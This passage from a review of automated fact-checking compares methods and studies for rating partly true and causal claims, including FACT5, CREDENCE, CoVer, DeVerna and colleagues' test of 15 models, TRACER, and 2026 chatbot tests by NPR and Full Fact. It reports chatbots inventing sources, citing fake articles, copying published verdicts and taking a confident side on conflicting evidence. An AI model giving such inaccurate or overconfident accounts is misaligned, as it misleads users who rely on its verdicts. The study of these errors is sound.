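The error is larger for a claim that is probably true. If the event and the cause each score 0.80 and the link scores 0.75, the claim has a 75% chance of being true. Multiplying the three scores gives 0.48, so a system with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject the claim.

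Multiplication can be correct if the verifier instead answers the question "Assuming that both things happened, did one cause the other?" The answer is then a conditional probability, which the system has to multiply by the chance that both things happened. The right formula therefore depends on how the designer words the question about the link.

The dependence between the parts also helps catch errors. A link can't be more probable than the event or the cause, so if the cause scores 0.30 and the link scores 0.90, at least one score is wrong. If the scores are consistent, the link's score alone is enough to judge whether a "because" claim is true, and the other two help explain why a claim failed.

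### Where the weights come from

A weighted average could in principle reflect how much the link matters. In the Texas example, the link would have to count more than 2.3 times as much as each other part to bring the average below 0.5.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) has a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to a question and for how central it is to the topic. To get the fact's weight, it subtracts 1 from each rating, divides by 4, multiplies each result by a chosen constant, and adds the two. A link rated 5 on both would get twice the weight of an event rated 3 on both. This is the same ratio as in the table above, and it is not enough to reject the claim. Using these weights to combine verdicts is an adaptation of the method, which is meant for deciding which facts a good answer should include.

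*MAD-Fact* (2025) instead gives more weight to facts that appear in more of the reference answers written by several models. This weighting is a poor guide to the importance of an invented link, because good reference answers about the Texas flood would mention the river and the storm but would rarely, if ever, say that cloud seeding caused the flood.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how much an error in the most important fact lowers a score that weights all facts equally. They collected chatbot answers to 6,733 questions and had GPT-4o change the most important fact in each answer, for example changing the number of planets in the solar system from eight to nine. For questions with a single correct answer, this lowered the average FActScore only from 82.6% to 76.6%. When they counted only the facts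 the model had labelled "vital", the score fell from 72.8% to 48.7%.

They also tried a strict rule that flags an answer if any vital fact is unsupported. It flagged 89.5% of the altered answers, but also 45.0% of the originals, some of which may have contained real errors. They leave open how to choose numerical weights. Their method also relies on a user's question to determine which facts are vital, but social media posts often come without one.

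### Turning a score into a rating

Chen and colleagues tested a simple way to convert part verdicts into PolitiFact's six ratings. They calculated the share of sub-questions answered "yes" and divided the range from 0 to 1 into six equal bands, from Pants on Fire to True. On 50 claims with human-written questions, this gave a macro-F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.16 for random guessing. After one of the researchers removed irrelevant questions, the macro-F1 rose to 0.46, and the predicted rating differed from PolitiFact's by an average of 0.73 steps.

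On this scale, the Texas claim's average of 0.68 would make it Mostly True, and the weighted score of 0.53 would make it Half True. If the splitter left out the link, the average would be 0.97, which would make the claim True. The minimum of 0.10 falls in the Pants on Fire band, one step below PolitiFact's actual rating of False. A majority vote has only two outcomes, so it can't produce a middle rating.

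The strict rule gives the best result here but doesn't suit a graded scale in general. With yes-or-no verdicts, its score can only be 0 or 1. With probabilities, a minimum of 0.5 means the verifier is unsure about the weakest part, not that the claim is half true.

Different bands would not solve the problem, because PolitiFact has no fixed weights for the parts of a claim. It rated the advertisement about Romney and Ryan Half True when one of its two parts was true, but rated the Texas claim False even though two of its three parts were true. No rule that always gives a better rating for more true parts can fit both verdicts.

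Obama's statement about jobs is an even harder case. PolitiFact raised its rating after reconsidering how much credit he was claiming, although its findings on the parts had not changed. A rule based only on the part verdicts would give the same rating both times, whatever fixed weights it used. A system needs a separate judgement about the claim's main point to reproduce a decision like this.

The number of true parts also depends on how finely the splitter divides the claim. Suppose it breaks the event part into four statements: a river flooded, it was the Guadalupe, it was in Texas, and it happened on 4 July. Five of the six parts are then true, which is enough for a rating of True on Chen and colleagues' scale. The claim itself hasn't changed, and the strict rule would still refute it.

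### FACT5: letting a model choose the rating

In *FACT5*, Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan (2025) tested a pipeline in which a language model makes the final judgement. Their dataset has 150 statements that fact-checkers rated between January 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 111 came from PolitiFact and the rest from CNN, the Washington Post and Snopes. The researchers converted all the ratings to a five-step scale from False to True, with 42 statements rated False and 27 at each of the other steps. They counted the Washington Post's two-Pinocchio rating as Half True, although a statement with that rating may have no false part.

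The pipeline has six steps:

1. A model splits the statement into claims that make sense on their own.
2. It writes questions and search queries for each claim.
3. A search component retrieves web pages and selects the ten most relevant passages for each question.
4. The model answers each question and cites its sources.
5. It gives each claim one of the five ratings or "Unverifiable".
6. It reads the original statement along with the claims, answers, ratings and confidence scores, and then rates the whole statement.

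Step 1 might omit a causal link from the list of claims, since its instructions call for independent claims that do not refer to one another. The model could still identify the missing link in step 6, when it receives the original statement again. However, the pipeline would not have searched for evidence on that link, so the model would have to rely on its training or on whatever relevant evidence it had retrieved for the other claims.

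The researchers compared the pipeline with the same model given only the statement. The table shows the results for each model's first answer. Mean squared error is the average squared distance from the correct rating, with the ratings numbered 1 to 5.

| Model | Input | Statements rated | Mean squared error | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | statement only | 89 | 2.3 | 0.21 |
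| Gemini 1.5 Flash | full pipeline | 101 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | statement only | 72 | 3.7 | 0.14 |
| Mistral 7B | full pipeline | 135 | 1.6 | 0.27 |

Only the pipelines had a lower mean squared error than the 2.2 that always answering "Half True" would give on the full dataset. The comparison is rough because the error figures leave out statements that a model called "Unverifiable". Balanced accuracy includes them, and on that measure the pipelines scored only slightly above the 0.20 that comes from always giving the same rating. They usually came closer to the correct rating but seldom matched it exactly.

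The abstract's main result, a 71.9% reduction in Mistral's error, comes from a more generous test. The model answered three times, and the researchers kept whichever answer was closest to the correct rating. A real user doesn't know the correct rating and so couldn't make that choice. Even on this test, Mistral recognised only 22% of the Half True statements and rated 40% of them Mostly True.

Some of the errors in this test may involve false explanations. In its most common error, Mistral rated 20 False statements Mostly False, and it labelled six of them as oversimplifying a cause. In its most common error, Gemini rated 14 Half True statements Mostly True, and Mistral gave three of them the same label. Because a model assigned these labels, they are only a hint that true details led the models to overrate statements with weak causal reasoning.

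The experiment also doesn't show that a model combines part verdicts better than a formula would. The pipeline had web evidence and the comparison model had none, which could explain the whole improvement. A direct test would apply several aggregation rules to the same ratings from step 5. Akhter and colleagues' experiments don't answer this question either, because Qwen3-14B made all their claim-level judgements.

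### CREDENCE: two descriptions of the rule

Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, report that splitting claims into parts improved accuracy on five fact-checking datasets, but they describe their aggregation rule in two incompatible ways. They first write that the verdict on a claim is "the majority sub-claim label". Later they call the rule "policy-based, not majority vote". Under this second version, a claim is refuted if any part is refuted, uncertain if no part is refuted but at least one is uncertain, and supported only if every part is supported.

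Tran and colleagues' worked example fits only the strict rule. The claim is that a gene variant called APOE4 has three effects on nerve cells, including making one type degenerate. The verifier supported the first two parts and refuted the third, and they say that this produced the correct verdict, "refuted". A majority vote would have given "supported". They therefore seem to have used the strict rule, at least on SciFact, the dataset of scientific claims that this example comes from. Their accuracy figures are not enough to tell which rule they used on the other four datasets.

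They used Qwen3-8B to split the claims and a fine-tuned version of it to judge them.

| Dataset | Whole claim | CREDENCE splitting | FActScore splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

The largest gain, on SciFact, may be partly due to the balance of labels. Of the 188 claims, 124 were refuted, so always answering "refuted" would have scored 66%, well above the result for whole claims. A strict rule makes "refuted" more likely, which raises the score on such a dataset even if the model is no better at finding the false part.

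The labels also make this a poor test of partly true claims. Tran and colleagues removed the "unproven" and "mixture" claims from PubHealth, which made up about 44% of its test set. In LIAR-PLUS, which uses PolitiFact ratings, they counted Half True as "supported". A strict rule that rejected a Half True claim because one part was false would be marked wrong.

For causal claims, the more serious problem arises before aggregation. Under the splitting prompt, "A because B" becomes "A" and "B", which drops the causal link, so even the strict rule would accept the Texas claim. CREDENCE's quality checks would not detect the omission, because they test for statements that still contain several assertions, missing names or numbers, and repetition. The APOE4 example avoided this problem because its causal relation was in the verb "causing", which stayed in the third sub-claim.

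### CoVer: weighing conflicting evidence

*CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of conflict. Sources can disagree about a single fact, or the verdicts on different parts of a claim can differ. An example of the second is a post that reports a rise in deaths and blames COVID-19 vaccines for it. Evidence may support the rise but refute the explanation.

CoVer works mainly on the first kind, because it compares evidence with the whole claim instead of combining verdicts on its parts. GPT-4o marks each piece of evidence as supporting, refuting or irrelevant. It also scores each piece from 0 to 1 on how directly it addresses the claim's central point, how well details such as names and dates match, how reliable the source is and how much information it contains. The average of the four scores is the evidence's quality. CoVer adds up the quality scores for supporting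 and refuting evidence separately and chooses the verdict with the higher total, or "refuted" if the totals are equal.

This could go wrong on the Texas claim. Suppose the model treats a flight log and a flood record as supporting evidence, each with a quality of 0.7, and a meteorologist's rebuttal as refuting evidence with a quality of 0.9. The supporting evidence totals 1.4 against 0.9, so CoVer passes only the supporting evidence to its next step. The model then decides whether that evidence proves the claim, and a final check tests whether it directly confirms the central point. Either step could still reject the claim, since neither record shows what caused the flood. Zhang and colleagues reviewed errors and found that the model sometimes still accepted evidence for a real event as support for the claimed cause, but they don't report how often.

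CoVer was tested on ContraNote, a dataset built from Community Notes, the system through which X users add corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. One task has 33,686 posts with conflicting notes, 27,445 labelled "refuted" and 6,241 labelled "supported". CoVer reached 86.0% accuracy, the highest in the main comparison. Its macro-F1 was 68.0, below the 73.4 and 70.2 of two competing methods, because it correctly labelled only 31.4% of the supported posts. Its accuracy did not differ statistically significantly from that of either method.

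Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a simple shortcut could predict the labels. The shortcut labels a post "refuted" only if it has a note that calls it misleading and that other users rated helpful. This reached 81.5% accuracy but only 44.9 macro-F1, the same scores as labeling every post "refuted".

The result is odd, though, because the shortcut should have been right every time. By the dataset's definitions, every refuted post has such a note and no supported post does. The test therefore probably didn't apply the rule as described, and it can't rule out that the notes' ratings reveal the answer. A version of CoVer without the structured information about each note provides better evidence. Its accuracy on this task fell to 84.0%, but its macro-F1 rose to 71.7, so CoVer does not seem to have relied on that information.

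A smaller pilot test added a third label, "Partially Supported", for claims with at least one supported part and at least one unsupported or refuted part. CoVer scored 80.6% accuracy and 68.0 macro-F1, against 66.5 for the best competing method. Zhang and colleagues do not give separate results for the new label, so the test does not show how well CoVer recognises partly true claims. The label is also broad enough to cover the Texas seeding claim, the claim about a dam release that never happened and the advertisement that was right about Ryan but wrong about Romney.

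## How closely language models match fact-checkers' graded verdicts

FACT5's pipeline rated the parts of a claim before rating the whole. In larger comparisons, researchers usually give a model the full claim, ask for a single rating and count how often it matches the fact-checker's.

How closely a model matches fact-checkers' verdicts depends heavily on how many ratings it can choose from. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-3 agreed with PolitiFact on nearly 70% of claims when the only options were true and false. On PolitiFact's six-step scale, agreement ranged from 10% for claims rated True to 47% for claims rated Mostly True.

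### Fifteen models and six ratings

DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, all versions from 2024 or early 2025. In the main comparison, each model judged the same 6,137 claims, which PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. Each model received the claim, the name of the person or group that made it, and PolitiFact's definitions of its ratings. It could answer with one of those ratings or "Not enough information".

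In the basic test, the models received nothing else, although some could search the web. In a second test, a search component added summaries of the PolitiFact articles that best matched the claim, from a database of more than 24,000. The table gives macro-F1 over the six ratings.

| Model | Extra ability | Claim only | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o Search | web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
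| GPT-4o mini | – | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini Search | web search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| o1 | reasoning | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| o3-mini | reasoning | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | reasoning | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | reasoning and web search | 0.25 | 0.88 |
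| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | – | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | – | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | – | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | – | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | – | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Without summaries or web search, the models did badly. GPT-4o chose PolitiFact's rating for 27% of claims. Always answering "False", the most common rating in the sample, would have matched 31%, though with a macro-F1 of only 0.08.

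Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did little better than ordinary ones. The largest gain was 0.12, by o1 over GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.06 higher than DeepSeek-V3, o3-mini scored nearly the same as GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored slightly lower than the ordinary Flash model.

Web search helped the two OpenAI models a great deal but lowered the scores of both Gemini models, which seem to have made little use of it. Flash cited a web page in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and Flash Thinking cited none. GPT-4o Search cited at least one page in 64% of its answers, and in 46% it cited PolitiFact's own article about the claim it was judging.

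PolitiFact's archive contains causal claims. One example in the paper is a congresswoman's statement that government shutdowns in 2013 and 2018 each cost the economy billions of dollars, which PolitiFact rated True. But the paper doesn't break down its results by type of claim, so they don't show how the models handled false explanations.

### How much of the score is lookup

GPT-3.5 wrote each summary from a PolitiFact article, and the researchers added PolitiFact's verdict at the end. For 98% of claims, the six summaries that the model received included the matching one, so a model could score well by finding that summary and copying its rating.

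The paper gives scores for each rating in the best and worst runs. The scores suggest that the best model copied a lot.

| PolitiFact's rating | Claims | F1, GPT-4o Search with six summaries | F1, Llama 3.2 3B with the claim only |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 639 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Mostly True | 910 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| Half True | 907 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Mostly False | 929 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| False | 1,931 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
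| Pants on Fire | 821 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

A model that weighed the evidence for itself would probably do worst on the middle ratings. In FACT5, Mistral recognised only 22% of Half True statements. But GPT-4o Search did better on Half True than on True or False. It did worst on Pants on Fire, recognising 64% of those claims and probably rating most of the others False. The search component also found the matching summary less often for Pants on Fire claims. Without PolitiFact's verdict to copy, a model may recognise that a claim is false but not that PolitiFact considered it ridiculous.

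Given only the claim, Llama 3.2 3B labelled about 70% of all claims Mostly False and almost never answered True or Half True. Its F1 of 0.27 on Mostly False therefore doesn't mean it could recognise claims with an element of truth.

Copying the right verdict still takes some skill. Llama 3.2 3B received the same summaries as the larger models and scored only 0.38. A system that copies verdicts reliably is useful when an old claim resurfaces, which happens often, but it would not have helped with the Texas claim before PolitiFact published its fact-check.

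DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their reasoning. Their experiment can't rule out reasoning as the main limitation, because no model received PolitiFact's evidence without its verdict. They acknowledge that they did not test breaking news. Only about 3% of claims lacked a matching summary, and the models often rated those claims when they should have answered "Not enough information".

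The summaries raised macro-F1 by an average of 233% in relative terms, which Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes as an improvement in accuracy. A relative increase can be large simply because the starting score was low. Llama 3.2 11B improved by 336% but reached only 0.64, while GPT-4o Search improved by 21% and reached 0.92.

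### PolitiFact-Hidden: evidence without the ruling

Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, come closer to testing whether a model can derive a rating from evidence. Their dataset, PolitiFact-Hidden, pairs 14,994 claims with the evidence paragraphs from PolitiFact's articles. They removed the closing paragraphs that explain the ruling so that a model can't copy the verdict.

The study focused mainly on half-truths by omission. It merged PolitiFact's ratings into three labels. Mostly True and Half True became "Half-True", Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire became "False", and True remained a separate label. The test set has 2,000 claims from 2020 to 2025, of which 1,501 are False, 406 Half-True and 93 True.

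GPT-4o mini annotated the data, marking each evidence sentence as "presented" if the claim stated or implied it and as "hidden" if the claim left it out. It also used PolitiFact's ruling to write down each claim's intent, the conclusion the claim invites readers to draw, so the "correct" intent is PolitiFact's reading of the claim. People who checked samples agreed with 88% of the evidence labels and with 92–99% of the model's approvals on four measures of intent quality.

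TRACER, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, reviews a verdict that another system has already reached:

1. A small classifier sorts the evidence sentences into presented and hidden.
2. A version of GPT-4o mini trained for the task writes the claim's intent.
3. A model lists assumptions that the intent depends on. For each one, it asks whether the intent would still hold if the assumption were false. If not, TRACER looks for hidden sentences that support or contradict the assumption.
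4. A model reconsiders the verdict in the light of those sentences. If there are none, the verdict stands.

In the paper's worked example, a politician cites a 50-year low in unemployment as proof that the government's economic policies work. The figure is right, so a standard system labels the claim True. The hidden evidence includes that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work and that many discouraged workers were no longer counted. TRACER changes the label to Half-True.

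The next table shows results on the test set as percentages. Chain-of-thought prompting and HiSS both have a language model reason step by step, and Tang and colleagues ran each with and without TRACER. Flan-T5 is an older language model. The CheckWhy method builds on the argument structures that Si and colleagues developed.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Half-True precision | Half-True recall | Half-True F1 |
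|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckWhy method | 65.9 | 54.6 | 34.3 | 58.1 | 43.1 |
| Flan-T5 | 70.0 | 50.4 | 44.1 | 27.3 | 33.7 |
| Chain of thought | 76.3 | 64.3 | 45.0 | 63.8 | 52.8 |
| Chain of thought with TRACER | 78.5 | 68.0 | 48.5 | 79.3 | 60.2 |
| HiSS | 78.3 | 59.4 | 53.7 | 37.9 | 44.4 |
| HiSS with TRACER | 81.9 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 66.8 | 60.5 |

Adding TRACER improved HiSS's performance on Half-True claims by 16.1 points on the test set and 9.8 points on a smaller development set. Chain of thought improved less, by 7.4 and 4.0 points. Most of the test-set improvement came from recall. With TRACER, HiSS found two-thirds of the Half-True claims, up from just over a third, but nearly half of the claims it labelled Half-True still belonged in other categories.

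The accuracy figures look better than they are, because always answering "False" would have scored 75%. Even the best method here, which was given PolitiFact's own evidence, scored only seven points higher. The scores aren't directly comparable with those in DeVerna and colleagues' study, because the methods, labels and claims differ, but they suggest that a model does much worse when it has PolitiFact's evidence but not its verdict.

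### From omissions to invented causes

TRACER's intent step would help with causal claims that a speaker only hints at. For example, the statement that Rainmaker seeded clouds in Texas two days before the flood is literally true. TRACER could infer the intended message, that seeding caused the flood, and then list an assumption behind it, such as that the material was still in the air two days later. If the evidence showed that seeding material lasts only two to four hours, the intended message would fail and the statement would lose its True label.

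The review could also catch some mistakes made earlier in a pipeline. If a splitter dropped the causal link from "The river flooded because Rainmaker seeded clouds" and the pipeline rated the claim True, TRACER would go back to the original sentence, which still contains the link.

The step that Tang and colleagues call causality analysis tests whether leaving something out affects the claim's message, not whether one event caused another. In the unemployment example, the part-time jobs and the discouraged workers weaken the impression of economic success, but they don't show whether the government's policies lowered unemployment. To check that, a fact-checker would want to know what else was happening in the economy and what unemployment would have been under other policies.

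Adding the missing facts can repair a half-truth by omission, since everything in it was accurate, but it would leave a false statement in the Texas claim. The correct label in PolitiFact-Hidden would be False, so a system that moved the claim from True to Half-True would still be wrong. The gain on Half-True therefore doesn't show how often TRACER would label such claims False.

Partly true composite claims appear under both the Half-True and False labels, mixed with other kinds of claim. Tang and colleagues treat Mostly True and Half True as ratings for accurate claims that lack context. But PolitiFact also uses Half True for claims that are partly wrong, such as the advertisement about Romney and Ryan, so some claims in the Half-True class contain a false part. The False class includes claims that PolitiFact rated Mostly False, which by definition have an element of truth.

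### Chatbots in 2026

Two organisations tested newer models in 2026, and both compared written answers with written fact-checks instead of asking for a rating.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. The two organizations chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question, such as whether something had happened, and a leading question that assumed it had. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, for a total of 180 answers.

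An answer counted as a debunk if it passed three tests:

- It began with an accurate yes or no, or challenged the false premise directly.
- It accurately analysed the premise or its sources at some point.
- It reached the correct conclusion.

An answer that failed all three counted as a complete failure, and anything in between counted as "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

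One of the stories pairs a true event with a false culprit. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots corrected the premise, as did Google's AI search summary. This is encouraging, because the damage was real and easy to confirm, so a chatbot could have taken it as support for the whole story. But this is only one story, and its false part was about who did it. News reports often state that outright, but they less often explain why a proposed natural cause is wrong.

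The muddled answers resemble mixed verdicts but are not helpful. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer did not mention until the sixth paragraph that Meta AI could find no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped early would have believed the story.

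AI summaries in search engines did worse than chatbots. Google's debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which it appeared, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. Every story in the test was false, which favours the chatbots, since one that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The test also doesn't measure whether a model that rejects a false explanation accepts the true event behind it.

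A year earlier, Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported NewsGuard's finding that chatbots spread false information twice as often as in August 2024. By then, developers had given chatbots web access and made them less likely to decline to answer. The 2025 finding came from a different NewsGuard test, so the better 2026 results don't establish a trend.

Full Fact tested language models on claims its staff were already checking. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim and put it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 shortly before publishing their fact-check, and again afterwards. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and six after. It did not say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. Some entries also cover several models.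 For example, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window was real, which the list counts as one error.

Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. Two come close to a true event with a false explanation:

- Grok said that a Manchester City Council lease notice was evidence that preparations for what became Number 10 North had begun before Andy Burnham, now prime minister, was elected to Parliament. The notice was real but unrelated.
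- Grok said that a picture of a traffic jam in Armenia showed people trying to leave Crimea because of fuel shortages. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that it came from the Burning Man festival in Nevada in 2023.

Like the Rainmaker flight report, the lease notice is a genuine document that people used to support something it doesn't show. The disputed link, however, concerned evidence and timing rather than cause and effect. In the second case, the traffic jam was real, but the claim gave the wrong cause and country. A model that identified the location could have rejected the explanation without any causal reasoning.

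Google said Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI also said the developer channel was not the typical ChatGPT experience, and that Full Fact had supplied links to posts instead of the images or videos. These are reasonable objections to treating the errors as typical of what users see. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had published its fact-checks, when the answers were easier to find.

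Full Fact's second round of questions shows how much published fact-checks can affect models' answers. After publication, Grok gave a correct answer about the lease notice, and all the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right. Some answers on other claims cited Full Fact's articles. Similar lookups probably raised GPT-4o Search's score on PolitiFact claims. However, two Gemini models still identified an AI-generated image of Earth as real.

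Later in 2026, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reported on a benchmark that put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* says there were five chatbots. Fact-checkers scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Several models described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, which made those answers partly true. The questions, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, didn't test composite claims. The daily repetition is still useful, because a single run can't show whether a model would give the same verdict the next day.

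Most of this evidence is in English. DeVerna and colleagues left out 55 Spanish-language fact-checks that they could not process reliably, and NPR asked its questions only in English. NPR also describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked the same questions in Chinese rather than English. A model's agreement with fact-checkers in one language may therefore not carry over to another, especially where a government controls much of the press.

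### What agreement with a fact-checker measures

A careful human checker would not always match PolitiFact. Snopes gave the same rating on 69.6% of the claims that both had checked, or 80% after excluding pairs that differed because Snopes has finer categories. With summaries, GPT-4o matched PolitiFact on 86% of claims and GPT-4o Search on 92%. The samples differ, but agreement this high is more likely to come from copying PolitiFact's verdicts than from independent judgement. A model that judged the claims independently might well match PolitiFact less often without being less accurate.

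A model can also disagree with a rating for good reason. A model that rated Obama's statement about jobs Mostly True would have been marked wrong until PolitiFact corrected its rating to Mostly True.

Macro-F1 also treats all disagreements alike. It penalizes a model as much for rating a Pants on Fire claim False as for rating it True, even though only the second answer would mislead anyone. Mean squared error, which FACT5 used, avoids this problem but assumes that the ratings are evenly spaced, although PolitiFact has never said they are.

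A correct label reached for a wrong reason is a more serious problem when the claim includes an invented explanation. A model that labeled the Texas claim False on the grounds that Rainmaker had never flown would get full credit, even though its reasoning was wrong about the flight and did not address the causal link.

Reading the whole answer, as NPR and Full Fact did, can expose such mistakes, but it takes far more work per claim. Even NPR checked only the central facts. Full Fact gives an example of an error that a limited check can miss. When asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then falsely said that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and cited fake news articles.

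## Recurring errors on partly true claims

Agreement with fact-checkers measures how often a model gives the wrong verdict, but not how it went wrong. Several errors recur on claims that are partly true or that allege a cause. The Texas flood provides an example of each error.

| Error | Example from the Texas flood |
|---|---|
| Overcommitment | The model says that climate change made the river rise as high as it did, although scientists had not settled the question |
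| Seeing a cause where none is shown | The model blames the seeding flight because it came two days before the flood |
| Letting a false assumption pass | Asked why the seeding flight flooded the river, the model explains how seeding produces rain |
| Rejecting the true part too | The model says that the flight never took place |
| Right label, wrong reason | The model rates the seeding claim False on the grounds that cloud seeding never produces any rain |

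Most of the findings come from related tasks, such as weighing conflicting evidence or answering questions with false assumptions. Researchers have seldom tested claims that attribute a real event to an invented cause, so the error rates below may not apply to them.

### Taking a side when the evidence is mixed

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) measured overcommitment on 285 AVeriTeC claims. Of these, 150 were labeled as having conflicting evidence or cherry-picking, 35 were labeled "not enough evidence", and 100 were labeled "supported" or "refuted". The models received the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected, so a poor search could not explain a one-sided verdict. Xu uses the term "Cherry-pick Override" for cases where a model answers "supported" or "refuted" but the correct label is "conflicting".

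One of the claims is that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

Four newer models then judged all the claims separately. In the table, "took a side" means that the model answered "supported" or "refuted".

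| Model | Took a side, conflicting evidence | Same, with a neutral prompt | Took a side, not enough evidence | Correct on clear claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% | 68% |

The main prompt strongly encouraged the "conflicting" label. It listed four situations that call for the label, told the models not to label such cases "refuted", and gave three worked examples, all labelled "conflicting". The neutral prompt only named the four labels and explained each in a few words. With the neutral prompt, the models gave a one-sided label to about 60% of the conflicting claims and mislabelled more of the clear claims as "conflicting" than they did with the main prompt. Defining the label carefully therefore prevented many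 errors without making the models overuse it.

The models also judged claims true or false when the evidence was insufficient, so the problem is not limited to conflicting evidence. The exact rates are uncertain because only 35 claims had insufficient evidence. A better search might supply missing evidence, but it can't help when a model already has the evidence for both sides.

To test whether the models had noticed the conflict, Xu showed them the same claims and evidence in a new conversation and asked whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation. The models had to quote a passage for each. Of the conflicting claims on which they had taken a side, GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of 44 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. They reported two sides in only 7.5% and 11.6%, respectively, of the clear claims they had judged correctly, so they were not simply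 agreeing with the question. The other two models failed a validity check set in advance because they often missed the conflict even in claims they had labelled "conflicting" themselves.

The separate question directs attention to the conflict, so the result doesn't prove that the models were using this information when they chose their verdicts. But it does mean that simple misreading is unlikely to explain most of these two models' errors. Xu cites Kalai and colleagues' argument that training and testing reward confident guesses over admitting uncertainty. That would explain why the models underused both labels that let them avoid taking a side, but the study did not test it.

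No remedy removed all of the errors. The panel in the next table is Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, deciding by majority vote unless otherwise noted.

| Remedy | Tested on | Took a side, conflicting evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a "conflicting" label | panel | 88.7% → 18.7% | 17% of clear claims wrongly labelled "conflicting" |
| Take a side only if no panel member answers "conflicting" | panel | 18.7% → 10.0% | correct on clear claims: 78% → 67% |
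| Take a side only if average confidence is at least 0.90 | panel | 18.7% → 10.7% | correct on clear claims: 78% → 65% |
| Let a second check for mixed evidence veto the verdict | panel | 18.7% → 10.0% | correct on clear claims: 78% → 65% |
| List the evidence for and against before deciding | GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% → 18.0% | clear claims wrongly labelled "conflicting": 9% → 20% |

A confidence threshold works poorly because the panel's average confidence was almost as high when it wrongly took a side (0.90) as when it took the correct side (0.93). Majority voting also caused some errors. In 13 of 27 cases, two panel members outvoted a third that had not taken a side.

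Listing the evidence first helped gpt-oss-120b without making it overuse "conflicting", but it didn't help Mistral Small 4. With this step, GPT-5.6 Terra avoided 17 errors but made 11 new ones by calling clear evidence conflicting. In 18 of the 27 cases where it still took a side, its list included evidence for the other side.

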